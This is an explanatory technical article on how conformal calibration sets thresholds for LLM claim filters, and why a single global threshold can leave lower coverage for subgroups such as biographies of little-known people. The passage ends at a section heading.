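# Calibrating Filters for False Claims by Subgroup: Why One Factuality Threshold Can Fail Some Medical and Biographical Questions

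## How a filter for false claims is calibrated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mix true and false statements in one fluent answer. To remove the false ones, a claim filter breaks the finished answer into short statements, gives each a score that should be higher the more likely the statement is to be true, and deletes those that score below a cutoff. Conformal calibration, a statistical technique, sets the cutoff using earlier answers whose statements someone has already checked. It guarantees that a share set in advance, say 90%, of filtered answers will contain no false statements. But that share is an average over all questions, and answers about obscure people or specialised subjects can fall well short of it.

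*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the version that later work builds on. This version applies the same cut-off to every question, whatever its subject, so we can call it the *global-threshold filter*.

### One answer through the filter

Suppose someone asks a model what amoxicillin does, and the model replies: "Amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic that stops the growth of bacteria. It also shortens a bout of flu, and doctors combine it with other medicines to treat stomach ulcers caused by the bacterium H. pylori." HealthLink BC, a Canadian public health information service, confirms most of this but not the claim about flu, since amoxicillin does not work against viral infections.

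The filter first splits the reply into *claims*, short statements that a reader could check separately. In practice, a language model does this and is told to add nothing. Each claim then receives a *factuality score*. The reply and the scores below are invented.

| Claim | True? | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic | Yes | 0.95 |
| It stops the growth of bacteria | Yes | 0.90 |
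| It shortens a bout of flu | No | 0.60 |
| With other medicines, it treats ulcers caused by H. pylori | Yes | 0.55 |

The *threshold* is the score below which the filter deletes a claim. With a threshold of 0.81, the filter deletes both the false claim about flu and the true, useful claim about ulcers. A language model then joins the remaining claims, all of them true, into prose: "Amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic. It works by stopping the growth of bacteria." Any threshold low enough to keep the ulcer claim would also keep the flu claim, which has a higher score.

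This procedure relies on two assumptions. The first is that the joining step neither adds nor drops a claim. The guarantee covers the list of claims, so it applies to the finished text only if the two match. The second is that it makes sense to judge each claim on its own. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) accept this for biographies but not for mathematics, where the filter may delete the second step of a solution and keep a third step that relies on it.

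### Where the scores come from

Three kinds of factuality score are common.

- **Agreement across repeated answers.** The model answers the same question several times, and a claim scores higher the more of those answers support it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that facts a model has learned will recur from one answer to the next, while invented ones will diverge.
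- **The model's probability that a claim is true.** The model judges the claim true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "true". Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed this measure under the name P(True).
- **Stated confidence.** The model simply writes down a number when asked how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for several commercial models these written numbers matched actual accuracy better than the models' internal probabilities did.

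To compute their agreement score, which they call frequency scoring, Mohri and Hashimoto draw five further answers from the model. Each answer counts 1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses the average of the five, so a claim that three answers support and two leave out scores 0.6.

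None of these scores reliably indicates whether a claim is true. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared them on 50 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using the 2025 model GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), with wide margins of error on all three. In a larger test in the same paper, the bigger GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding scored whole answers rather than single claims, and newer models may do better.

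A poor scoring method does not break the guarantee, because Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem holds even for scores drawn at random. But it makes the filter remove more true claims, since the threshold must rise until it excludes the false claims that scored well.

### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, the filter's designer needs a *calibration set* of questions and answers whose claims are already labeled true or false. The designer also picks an *error level*, written α, which is the share of filtered answers allowed to miss the filter's guarantee. If α is 0.1, the target is for 90% of filtered answers to meet the guarantee.

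Each calibration answer then has a *conformity score*, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. For the amoxicillin answer, this is 0.60, the score of the claim about flu. The conformity score equals the highest score of any false claim in the answer, provided the filter also deletes claims that score exactly at the threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, while Mohri and Hashimoto keep such claims and add a little random noise to prevent ties. If an answer has no false claims, its conformity score is below every possible threshold. Some studies allow a few false claims per answer, so their conformity score is the lowest threshold that leaves no more than the allowed number.

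With n calibration answers, the global-threshold filter works as follows.

1. Compute the conformity score of each calibration answer.
2. Sort the n conformity scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Take the conformity score at that rank as the threshold for every future answer.

Suppose ten calibration answers have these invented conformity scores, in order: 0.15, 0.28, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.93. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9. The ninth score, 0.81, is the threshold applied to the amoxicillin answer above. A stricter target of 90% gives a rank of ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10 and a threshold of 0.93, so only the first amoxicillin claim would remain.

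With ten calibration scores, a 95% target raises the rank to 11, which is one more than the number of scores. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) sets the threshold to infinity in that case, so the filter deletes every claim. A 90% target therefore needs at least nine calibration answers before the filter can keep any claims, and a 95% target needs at least nineteen.

### Why the guarantee holds

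The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new question together would not change their joint distribution. This holds when all the questions are independent draws from one fixed pool, but it would fail if the calibration questions were web searches and the later ones came from a hospital.

If we knew the new answer's conformity score, we could rank it with the ten calibration scores. Since nothing distinguishes the new question from the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the eleven positions. The chance that it is among the nine lowest is 9/11, or about 82%. In that case, it is no higher than 0.81, so a threshold of 0.81 removes every false claim in the answer. The amoxicillin answer, at 0.60, would have the seventh lowest score of the eleven.

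For any n and α, the same reasoning gives a probability of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never less than 1−α. The rank needs the "+1" because, with an 80% target, taking the eighth of ten scores would protect the new answer with a probability of only 8/11, or 73%. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that if no two scores tie, the probability is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the filter overshoots its target only slightly when the calibration set is large.

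This is the standard proof for split conformal calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives its general form. Statisticians normally use the method to produce a set of possible values wide enough to contain the right one, such as a range for tomorrow's temperature. Mohri and Hashimoto recognized that deleting claims makes an answer vaguer, and that a vaguer answer is like a wider set because it is compatible with more possibilities. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is compatible with more birthplaces than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky".

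The proof makes no assumption about how the language model works or how good its answers are. But it does take the labels as given. A claim counts as true if the labeller marked it true, so labelling errors carry over into the guarantee.

### The 2024 experiment

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4, then among the strongest models. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims, scored the claims and merged those that passed the filter. The inputs were the first 50 from each of three datasets: FActScore (writing biographies of named people), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (competition problems). Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, checking facts with Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from paid crowd-workers. They then randomly split each set of 50 in half, chose a threshold on one half and measured the result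 on the other, repeating this 1,000 times.

On average, the share of fully correct answers closely followed the target. The gain was largest for biographies, where filtering with the agreement score raised the share free of false claims from only about 25% to about 80% while keeping roughly half of the claims. For searches and mathematics problems, around 75% of answers were fully correct before filtering. The filter raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims for searches and a tenth for mathematics.

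These results come from very little data. Each threshold was set using 25 biographies and tested on the other 25, so a single biography moved the measured rate by four points. The standard deviation of that rate across splits was about nine points. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over questions, so anyone who calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months may have one that is too low because of an unlucky calibration set.

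### Coverage and retention

*Coverage* is the share of filtered answers that meet the guarantee, which is usually that no false claim remains. An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains no false claim. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote a detailed biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, describing him as a Colombian high jumper with medals and a personal best. The filter left only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

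A filter that deletes every claim would have perfect coverage, so evaluating a filter also requires measuring *retention*, the share of an answer's claims that the filter keeps, averaged over answers. The filter kept two of the four claims in the amoxicillin answer, a retention of 50%. Retention is a rough measure because it falls whether the filter deletes a false claim or a true one. Chen and colleagues separately report the share of true claims kept (two of three for amoxicillin) and the share of answers with at least one claim left.

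Rehman and Yeh's figures for GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, show how far the measures can differ. Their system searched Wikipedia before answering, and its factuality score measured each claim's similarity to the passages it found. The table gives their results on 60 Natural Questions items, averaged over 100 random splits into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The coverage column combines their figures for empty and non-empty answers.

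| Target | Answers with any claim left | Retention | Non-empty answers fully supported | Coverage, empty answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

At the 90% target, coverage is about 92%, but nearly half of the questions receive no answer, and only 85% of the non-empty answers are fully supported. The guarantee permits this because it doesn't apply separately to non-empty answers. Some of the content lost at the 95% target is lost because the calibration set is small. With 30 calibration answers the rank is 30, so the threshold equals the highest conformity score, and one false claim scored with high confidence determines which claims are kept for every other question. A better factuality score would keep more. The same system left fewer answers empty on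 TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, where 74% of answers still had some content at the 90% target.

### An average over all questions

The proof guarantees *marginal coverage*, meaning coverage averaged over every question the system might receive. Mohri and Hashimoto themselves warned that when a calibration set mixes several tasks or users, the share of correct answers within a single subject area, or for a single user, can be far from the target. Their experiment could hardly have detected such a difference, because 25 test biographies leave only a handful in any group one might examine.

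*Group-conditional coverage* is stronger because it requires coverage to reach the target within each named group of questions, such as those about little-known people. A group below the target has *under-coverage*, meaning that more of its answers than promised still contain a false claim. One way to pursue this stronger coverage is *per-group calibration*, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which repeats the four steps separately on each group's calibration data. The minimum sizes then apply to every group, so a group with eight labelled answers and a 90% target would lose all its claims. The *conditional conformal filter* of Cherian and colleagues instead fits the threshold as a function of chosen features of the question and answer. For a biography, one such feature is the number of views the person's Wikipedia page receives.

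## Why one threshold can meet its target and still fail a group

If we divide the questions into groups that do not overlap, overall (marginal) coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by size:

overall coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Here w is a group's share of all questions, c is its coverage and K is the number of groups. The global-threshold filter fixes only the overall coverage, so high coverage in one group can make up for low coverage in another. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a method that errs 5% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for men and never for women.

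Coverage can fall furthest below the target in small groups. If overall coverage is exactly 1−α and every other group has perfect coverage, all the failures are in one group, whose coverage is 1−α/w, where w is its share of the questions. With an 80% target, a group with 30% of the questions would have 33% coverage, and a group with 20% could fail every time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients on average but never for those under 25. By the same formula, this could happen only if at most 5% of patients were under 25.

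### An example with two groups

Suppose 700 questions ask about well-known people and 300 ask about obscure ones, and the target is 80%. The table shows the share of answers with no false claim left at three thresholds. The numbers are invented and omit the small correction for the size of the calibration set.

| Threshold | Coverage, well-known | Coverage, obscure | Overall coverage | Failures |
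|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% | 71% | 140 + 150 = 290 |
| 0.6 | 86% | 66% | 80% | 98 + 102 = 200 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 80% | 87.7% | 63 + 60 = 123 |

The global-threshold filter uses 0.6, the lowest of the three thresholds that reaches 80% coverage overall. Questions about obscure people make up 30% of the total but just over half of the failures at this threshold, and their coverage is 14 percentage points below the target.

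Now suppose the designer uses a threshold of 0.5 for well-known people and 0.7 for obscure ones. Both groups reach 80% coverage, with 140 failures in the well-known group and 60 in the obscure group. Equalising coverage has moved 42 failures from the obscure group to the well-known group. The total is still 200, because failing 20% of each group means failing 20% of all 1,000 questions.

Reducing the total number of failures would take better scores or a stricter filter. A threshold of 0.7 for everyone brings both groups to at least 80% and cuts the total to 123, but it also deletes more claims about well-known people, including true ones.

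Groups with equal coverage may still be unequal in other ways. With separate thresholds, answers about obscure people lose more claims and become vaguer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which people made decisions using prediction sets, which list several possible answers. Sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal results than sets with only marginal coverage. The researchers suggest equalising set sizes instead. For a claim filter, the closest equivalent would be to keep the same share of claims in each group. But a filter gives readers prose rather than a list of options, so the finding may not apply to filters.

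### Gaps in practice

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, measured gaps of this kind on a related task. Their system samples several answers to a question, scores them with a second model, the verifier, and keeps those whose scores meet a threshold. Coverage here is the share of questions for which the system keeps at least one correct answer. The table shows their results with a single threshold for all questions.

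| Questions | Target | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, ten groups | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), five groups | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% |
| TriviaQA, two groups | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

The figures for real questions may exaggerate the problem, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low and because Ye and colleagues grouped the questions partly by the same verifier scores that the threshold acts on. Noise cannot explain the gap in the simulation, which used 10,000 questions for calibration and another 10,000 for testing. More calibration data would not close that gap, because it only brings the threshold closer to the value that gives 90% overall. For claim filtering itself, Cherian and colleagues found a gap between biographies of people with rarely and frequently viewed Wikipedia pages.

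### Groups with more false claims

The simplest reason for a gap is that a model makes more mistakes about some subjects. An answer with no false claims before filtering passes at any threshold, so a group with many such answers starts with higher coverage. In the invented example, suppose that 65% of answers about well-known people and 15% of answers about obscure people have no false claims before filtering, and that a threshold of 0.6 removes every false claim from 60% of the flawed answers in each group. Coverage is then 65% + 0.6 × 35% = 86% for well-known people and 15% + 0.6 × 85% = 66% for obscure ones, as in the table. The gap appears even though the filter works equally well on the flawed answers of both groups.

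Flawed answers in the weaker group may also contain more false claims each, and a single false claim that scores high enough to pass the filter makes the whole answer fail. If each false claim independently has a 10% chance of passing, the filter removes every false claim from an answer with two of them 81% of the time, but from an answer with six only 53% of the time.

Error rates can differ widely between subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had the small open model LLaMA-3-8B complete factual sentences, such as where a person was born. It was right 52% of the time for subjects with the most Wikipedia page views and 5% of the time for those with the fewest. Larger models get more facts right, so these rates are not a guide to current systems.

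A gap can arise this way even when the scores remain good. *SpanUQ* (2026) introduces a method that estimates how uncertain a model is about each passage it writes. In the biographies used for training, average uncertainty was 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000 page views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. Yet the method ranked passages almost as well for the little-known people. Its AUROC, a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.937 for them, less than 0.02 below the figure for better-known people. The test data had a similar mix of certain and uncertain passages at each level of fame, so the comparison measures ranking quality separately from the amount of uncertainty.

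### Scores that miss confident falsehoods

Scores can also work less well in one group than in another. The hardest errors to catch are confident falsehoods, which a model produces in much the same way as it recalls facts. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. This helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but may also lead it to write that he was born there.

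To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's access to the subject's name while it chose the next word. If this strongly changed the model's predictions, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. Five ways of detecting errors, including the model's own probability for its answer, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, against 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Scoring how well repeated answers agree, as many claim filters do, also worked poorly on the association-driven errors.

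Errors of this kind were more common for famous subjects. They made up 14% of all completions in the most-viewed group and 1% in the least-viewed group, or about 29% and 1% of the errors in each group. Obscure subjects had far more errors overall, but a larger share of the errors about famous subjects was hard to detect. The experiment tested single facts rather than whole biographies, so it is unclear how the two effects would balance in longer answers.

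A different problem arises when confidence scores do not fall as accuracy falls. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend products and state their confidence in each. With Mistral Large and a catalogue of toys on Amazon, 52.1% of the recommended items existed when the user's test item was popular, and 28.2% when it was obscure. The model's average confidence was essentially the same in both cases. A conformal cutoff on confidence never lowered the share of nonexistent items by more than 1.65 percentage points in any of the 48 settings tested. Unlike a claim filter's guarantee, the cutoff's guarantee concerned how many real items it kept, but a claim filter using the same scores could avoid false items only by deleting most of the real ones too.

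Separate thresholds can correct for scores that are too high throughout a group, but not for scores that are in the wrong order. Suppose every false claim in one group scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and every true claim scores above 0.8. A global threshold of 0.5 keeps all the false claims, but a threshold of 0.75 for that group removes them and keeps every true claim. If the false claims instead score above the true ones, no threshold can remove them and keep the true claims, so a better scoring method is needed.

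Filters may have particular trouble ranking correct statements above incorrect ones when the statements are very short. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that confidence scores ranked whole lines of an answer much better than the individual facts within them, and that the scores of correct and incorrect facts overlapped heavily.

### Longer answers

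Longer answers are more likely to contain a false claim, even if every claim is equally reliable. Suppose each claim that remains after filtering is true with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all the claims in an answer are true is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, for 20 claims and 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, for 40. If one group's answers keep 20 claims and another's keep 40, the first group meets an 80% target and the second misses it.

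Longer answers also tend to be less accurate per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that about 94.5% of the facts in biographies were correct when the model had to write 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500 words. If there is one claim for every ten words and errors are independent, a 100-word biography would be free of errors 57% of the time before filtering. A 500-word biography would be free of errors 6% of the time if accuracy per claim stayed at 94.5%, and less than 1% of the time at 90.5%.

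Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses someone with a namesake may get the birthplace, career and awards all wrong. Because errors then concentrate in fewer answers, more answers are entirely correct than multiplying the claims' individual probabilities would suggest. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, build a filter around the product of the claims' estimated probabilities of being true. They assume independence only to work out how many claims an ideal version could keep, and their coverage guarantee holds without that assumption.

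Answer length can hurt a different group than the other causes do. A model may write more about famous people, and a filter keeps more claims when scores are high, so answers about famous people can have more chances to include an error even though each claim is more likely to be correct.

### Failed answers and false claims

An answer with five false claims counts as one failure in coverage, just like an answer with one. How two groups rank can therefore depend on whether we count failed answers or false claims, as in this invented example.

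| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10 | 10 |
| Claims kept per answer | 10 | 10 |
| Answers with a false claim | 4 | 2 |
| False claims in each of those answers | 1 | 5 |
| Total false claims | 4 | 10 |
| Coverage if no false claims are allowed | 60% | 80% |
| Coverage if up to three are allowed | 100% | 80% |

Group A has worse coverage because twice as many of its answers contain an error, but a reader of group B's answers would encounter more than twice as many false claims. If the standard allows up to three false claims per answer, group B has worse coverage. Cherian and colleagues used this looser standard for biographies because their scores were less accurate at separating true claims from false ones there than in medical answers, and a filter that allowed no false claims would have deleted too much.

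The distinction also affects the earlier comparison, in which both filters had 200 failures. Suppose each failed answer about an obscure person contains three false claims and each failed answer about a well-known person contains one. The global threshold then leaves 306 + 98 = 404 false claims, and the separate thresholds leave 180 + 140 = 320. If failed answers about well-known people contained three false claims and those about obscure people contained one, separate thresholds would raise the total from 396 to 480. Equal coverage can thus reduce or increase the number of false claims readers receive, even when the number of failed answers stays the same.

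### Why no filter can guarantee every question

Since a group's average can hide failures, it would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for each question. Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees coverage of 1−α for every question, whatever the distribution of questions and answers, its output must be almost uninformative for nearly any question that has no chance of occurring twice. If the answer is a number, the predicted range must have infinite expected length. If the answer comes from a fixed list of labels, the prediction set must include each label with a probability of at least 1−α.

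In one possible labelling, every claim in an answer is false, and only an empty answer is safe. With a 90% target, the filter would therefore have to return nothing at least 90% of the time.

This is because the calibration set does not contain the new question. The filter's designer may have labelled many similar questions, but without further assumptions the new one could be an exception that the model gets entirely wrong. The calibration data would look the same either way, so a filter that must be safe for such an exception has to be just as strict when the question is an ordinary one. Assuming that similar questions have similar error rates would help, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

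Barber and colleagues point out that a trivial rule satisfies the requirement. Applied to claims, it would ignore the scores, delete the entire answer with 90% probability, and otherwise leave it untouched. Each question would have at least 90% coverage, but nobody would learn which claims to trust.

The theorem does not apply to questions that recur. If people ask a medical chatbot exactly the same question hundreds of times, its designer can calibrate on earlier answers to that question alone. Any written question has some tiny chance of recurring, but this rarely helps in practice. A 90% target requires at least nine exact matches, and a designer with a few thousand labelled answers will have none for most new questions.

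### Why someone must choose the groups

Barber and colleagues next considered a weaker requirement, that coverage reach 1−α in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to lower the overall error level from α to αδ. For 95% coverage in every group with at least 10% of the questions, the error level becomes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Even if all the failures fell within one such group, its coverage would still be at least 95%. But the filter would need 99.5% coverage overall. It would need at least 199 calibration answers to keep any claims, and it would usually delete most claims even then.

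They proved that no method can produce predicted ranges essentially shorter than those from this approach and simple variations on it. The difficulty is that "every possible group" includes groups nobody would name in advance, such as the exact set of questions on which the method does worst. Protecting every group therefore means protecting against the worst cases wherever they occur.

The problem becomes manageable if a limited list of groups is fixed before calibration. Vovk proved that calibrating each group separately keeps its error rate at or below the chosen level, assuming only exchangeability. Barber and colleagues extended the idea to groups that may overlap. Their method finds the cutoff for each sufficiently large group a case belongs to, then uses the most cautious one. They also showed that useful predictions require more data when the collection of groups is more complex.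 *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group guarantees as one partial way around the impossibility result. Another is to require that errors balance out under chosen weightings of the questions, which is the idea behind the conditional conformal filter.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen groups, and it is still an average within each one. Suppose the 300 obscure people in the example include 200 athletes and 100 scientists. If coverage is 90% for the athletes and 60% for the scientists, 240 of the 300 answers are clean, which meets the group's 80% target exactly. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) raises a similar concern about predictions of income, where equal coverage for men and women could still leave women with low incomes poorly covered. Splitting the groups further would reveal such differences, but each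 split leaves fewer labelled answers for setting a threshold.

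## Biographies grouped by Wikipedia page views

Language models make more mistakes about people who appear rarely in their training data, so biographies are useful for finding groups where a filter fails too often. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write thousands of biographies. They grouped the people by Wikipedia page views and compared the global-threshold filter with their own conditional conformal filter. The global-threshold filter failed more often for little-known people. The conditional filter brought every group's failure rate close to the target by deleting more claims about little-known people and fewer about well-known ones.

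### Why page views

The ideal measure would be how often each person appears in the text the model learned from. OpenAI has not published that text, but page views are a reasonable substitute because people whom many readers look up have usually been written about a lot.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had already used page views in this way in *FActScore*. Their measure, also called FActScore, is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four world regions, and asked three AI systems for a biography of each. Paid fact-checkers then compared every claim with Wikipedia. To estimate fame, Min and colleagues took the larger of the page's view count and the number of times the person appears across Wikipedia, since either could be too low if a name or page title failed to match.

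ChatGPT scored 58% on average, but its score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous. Perplexity's system, which searched the web before answering, averaged 71.5%, but its score also fell by half between those groups. Web search therefore did not remove the gap, at least in 2023.

Cherian and colleagues used only page views, and only from January 2023. This measure probably overstates how much training text a model had about someone briefly in the news that month, and understates it for a historical figure whom many books discuss but few people look up. It also leaves out people without a Wikipedia page, about whom models may have the least information.

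### How the researchers built the dataset

Cherian and colleagues sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each. GPT-4o, a newer model, split the biographies into claims. For the main comparison, each claim's factuality score was its agreement with five more answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The labels also came from a language model. Min and colleagues had paid about $4 per biography for human labels, so labeling 8,516 biographies at that price would cost about $34,000. Cherian and colleagues instead adapted the automatic version of FActScore. A search program finds the most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model checks whether they support each claim. The model is also given its labels for earlier claims, which helps keep the labels consistent.

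"True" in this experiment therefore means that a model found support for the claim in the retrieved passages. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version estimates FActScore with an error below 2%, but that is the error in a system's average score. Wrong labels can cancel out in an average, but calibration depends on each label. Some true claims about obscure people will count as false because their Wikipedia pages are short. False claims can also count as true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out that FActScore checks each claim separately, so a biography that mixes up two people with the same name can get a perfect score.

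### Up to three false claims

In this experiment, a biography passes if the filter leaves no more than three false claims. Its conformity score is the lowest threshold that achieves this. Suppose a biography contains five false claims, with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the filter deletes claims that score at or below the threshold, the conformity score is 0.4, because three false claims score higher than that. If no false claims were allowed, the conformity score would be 1.0.

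Any biography with three or fewer false claims passes without filtering. A biography that the filter cuts to three claims also passes, even if all three are false. The standard also counts a wrong birth year the same as an invented criminal conviction.

Cherian and colleagues loosened the standard because their scores were less accurate for biographies than for medical answers. They acknowledge that even a few errors are sometimes unacceptable, and suggest that the looser standard suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending holiday activities.

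They also tested the stricter standard. Each biography could have a different guaranteed probability of success, lowered where necessary to keep more claims. When the filter allowed no false claims, the guaranteed probability was rarely above 50%. These probabilities were accurate, since biographies passed about as often as guaranteed. But a user who wanted to keep most of a biography would usually have had at most a 50% chance that the remaining text was free of errors.

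### Five groups of unequal size

The main comparison used 5,890 biographies for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and the researchers repeated it with 200 random splits. The table shows the five groups with the boundaries given in the paper. The number of biographies in each group was calculated from the shares the paper reports.

| Group | Page views in January 2023, as printed | Share of people | Calibration biographies | Test biographies |
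|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent | 1,000,000 or more | 8.7% | about 512 | about 218 |
| Frequent | 100,000 to 999,999 | 30.9% | about 1,820 | about 773 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 99,999 | 39.5% | about 2,327 | about 988 |
| Rare | 100 to 999 | 19.3% | about 1,137 | about 483 |
| Very rare | under 100 | 1.5% | about 88 | about 38 |

The boundaries for the most popular groups are probably misprints. If 8.7% of people had at least a million views, the 95th percentile would be at least a million too. Cherian and colleagues capped view counts at the 95th percentile, yet their plot of views for 424 of the people ends near 100,000. The top group more likely starts at 100,000 views and the next at 10,000. These boundaries would fit both the plot and FActScore, whose "very frequent" level begins at 100,000. The order of the groups is the same either way, so the comparison between popular and obscure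 people still holds.

Cherian and colleagues show the results for each group as box plots, without printing the values. The global-threshold filter's failure rate varied with popularity. They describe the probability of a correct output as "substantially lower" for people likely to be under-represented in the model's training text.

A problem in the smallest group would barely change overall coverage. Even if every biography of a very rare person failed, the overall failure rate would rise by at most 1.5 percentage points. The result for that group is also the least certain. With 38 test biographies and a true failure rate of 10%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about five points. Averaging over 200 splits reduces this noise, but all the splits reuse the same 130 or so very rare people, who may not be typical.

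### Coverage as a set of weighted averages

The conditional filter builds on a general method for prediction sets. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start by rewriting what coverage means. Let Z be 1 if a filtered answer passes and 0 if it fails. Marginal coverage of exactly 1−α means that the difference Z − (1−α) averages to zero over all questions. Gibbs and colleagues require the average to stay at zero when some questions count more than others:

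E[f(X) × (Z − (1−α))] = 0, for every weighting f in a chosen collection

Here E denotes the average, X the chosen features of the question and answer, and f(X) the weight. Different collections of weightings give different guarantees.

- If every question has a weight of 1, the condition is marginal coverage.
- If questions in one group have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0, it is coverage within that group.
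- If the weight is the number of page views, coverage must reach the target when users ask about people in proportion to their page views.
- If the collection includes every possible weighting, coverage must reach the target for each kind of question separately, which no useful method can guarantee without further assumptions.

In the earlier invented example with an 80% target, a threshold of 0.6 gave 86% coverage for well-known people, who were 70% of the total, and 66% for obscure people. With equal weights, the average difference from the target is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, so marginal coverage is exactly 80%. If only obscure people count, the average difference is −0.3 × 0.14 = −0.042, and the condition fails. Thresholds of 0.5 for well-known people and 0.7 for obscure people meet both conditions.

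### Finding a quantile with the pinball loss

To meet its target, the global-threshold filter needs a threshold at least as high as a share 1−α of conformity scores. This threshold is the 1−α *quantile*, which can be found by sorting the scores. Sorting no longer works if the threshold should change smoothly with page views, because few people have exactly the same number of views. *Quantile regression* instead fits a curve by minimising a penalty.

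The penalty is the *pinball loss*. For a threshold θ and a conformity score S, it is:

- (1−α) × (S − θ) if S is at or above θ
- α × (θ − S) if S is below θ

A threshold below S leaves too many false claims, while one above S is stricter than necessary. With α = 0.2, the penalty for being too low is four times the penalty for being too high by the same amount.

We can see why this penalty leads to the right quantile by using the ten invented conformity scores from earlier: 0.15, 0.28, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.93. Raising θ slightly increases the loss at a rate of 0.2 for each score below θ and decreases it at a rate of 0.8 for each score above θ.

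| Position of θ | Scores below | Scores above | Rate of change in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.63 and 0.72 | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −1 |
| Between 0.72 and 0.81 | 8 | 2 | 8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Between 0.81 and 0.93 | 9 | 1 | 9 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = +1 |

The total loss is lowest from 0.72 to 0.81, where eight of the ten scores are below the threshold and two are above it.

Quantile regression replaces the single number θ with a function g of the features. For the main biography comparison, Cherian and colleagues used a cubic curve:

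g(v) = β₀ + β₁v + β₂v² + β₃v³

Here v is the number of page views, capped at the 95th percentile because a few extremely popular pages caused numerical problems. Fitting finds the four coefficients β that minimize the total pinball loss.

### Adding the new question to the fit

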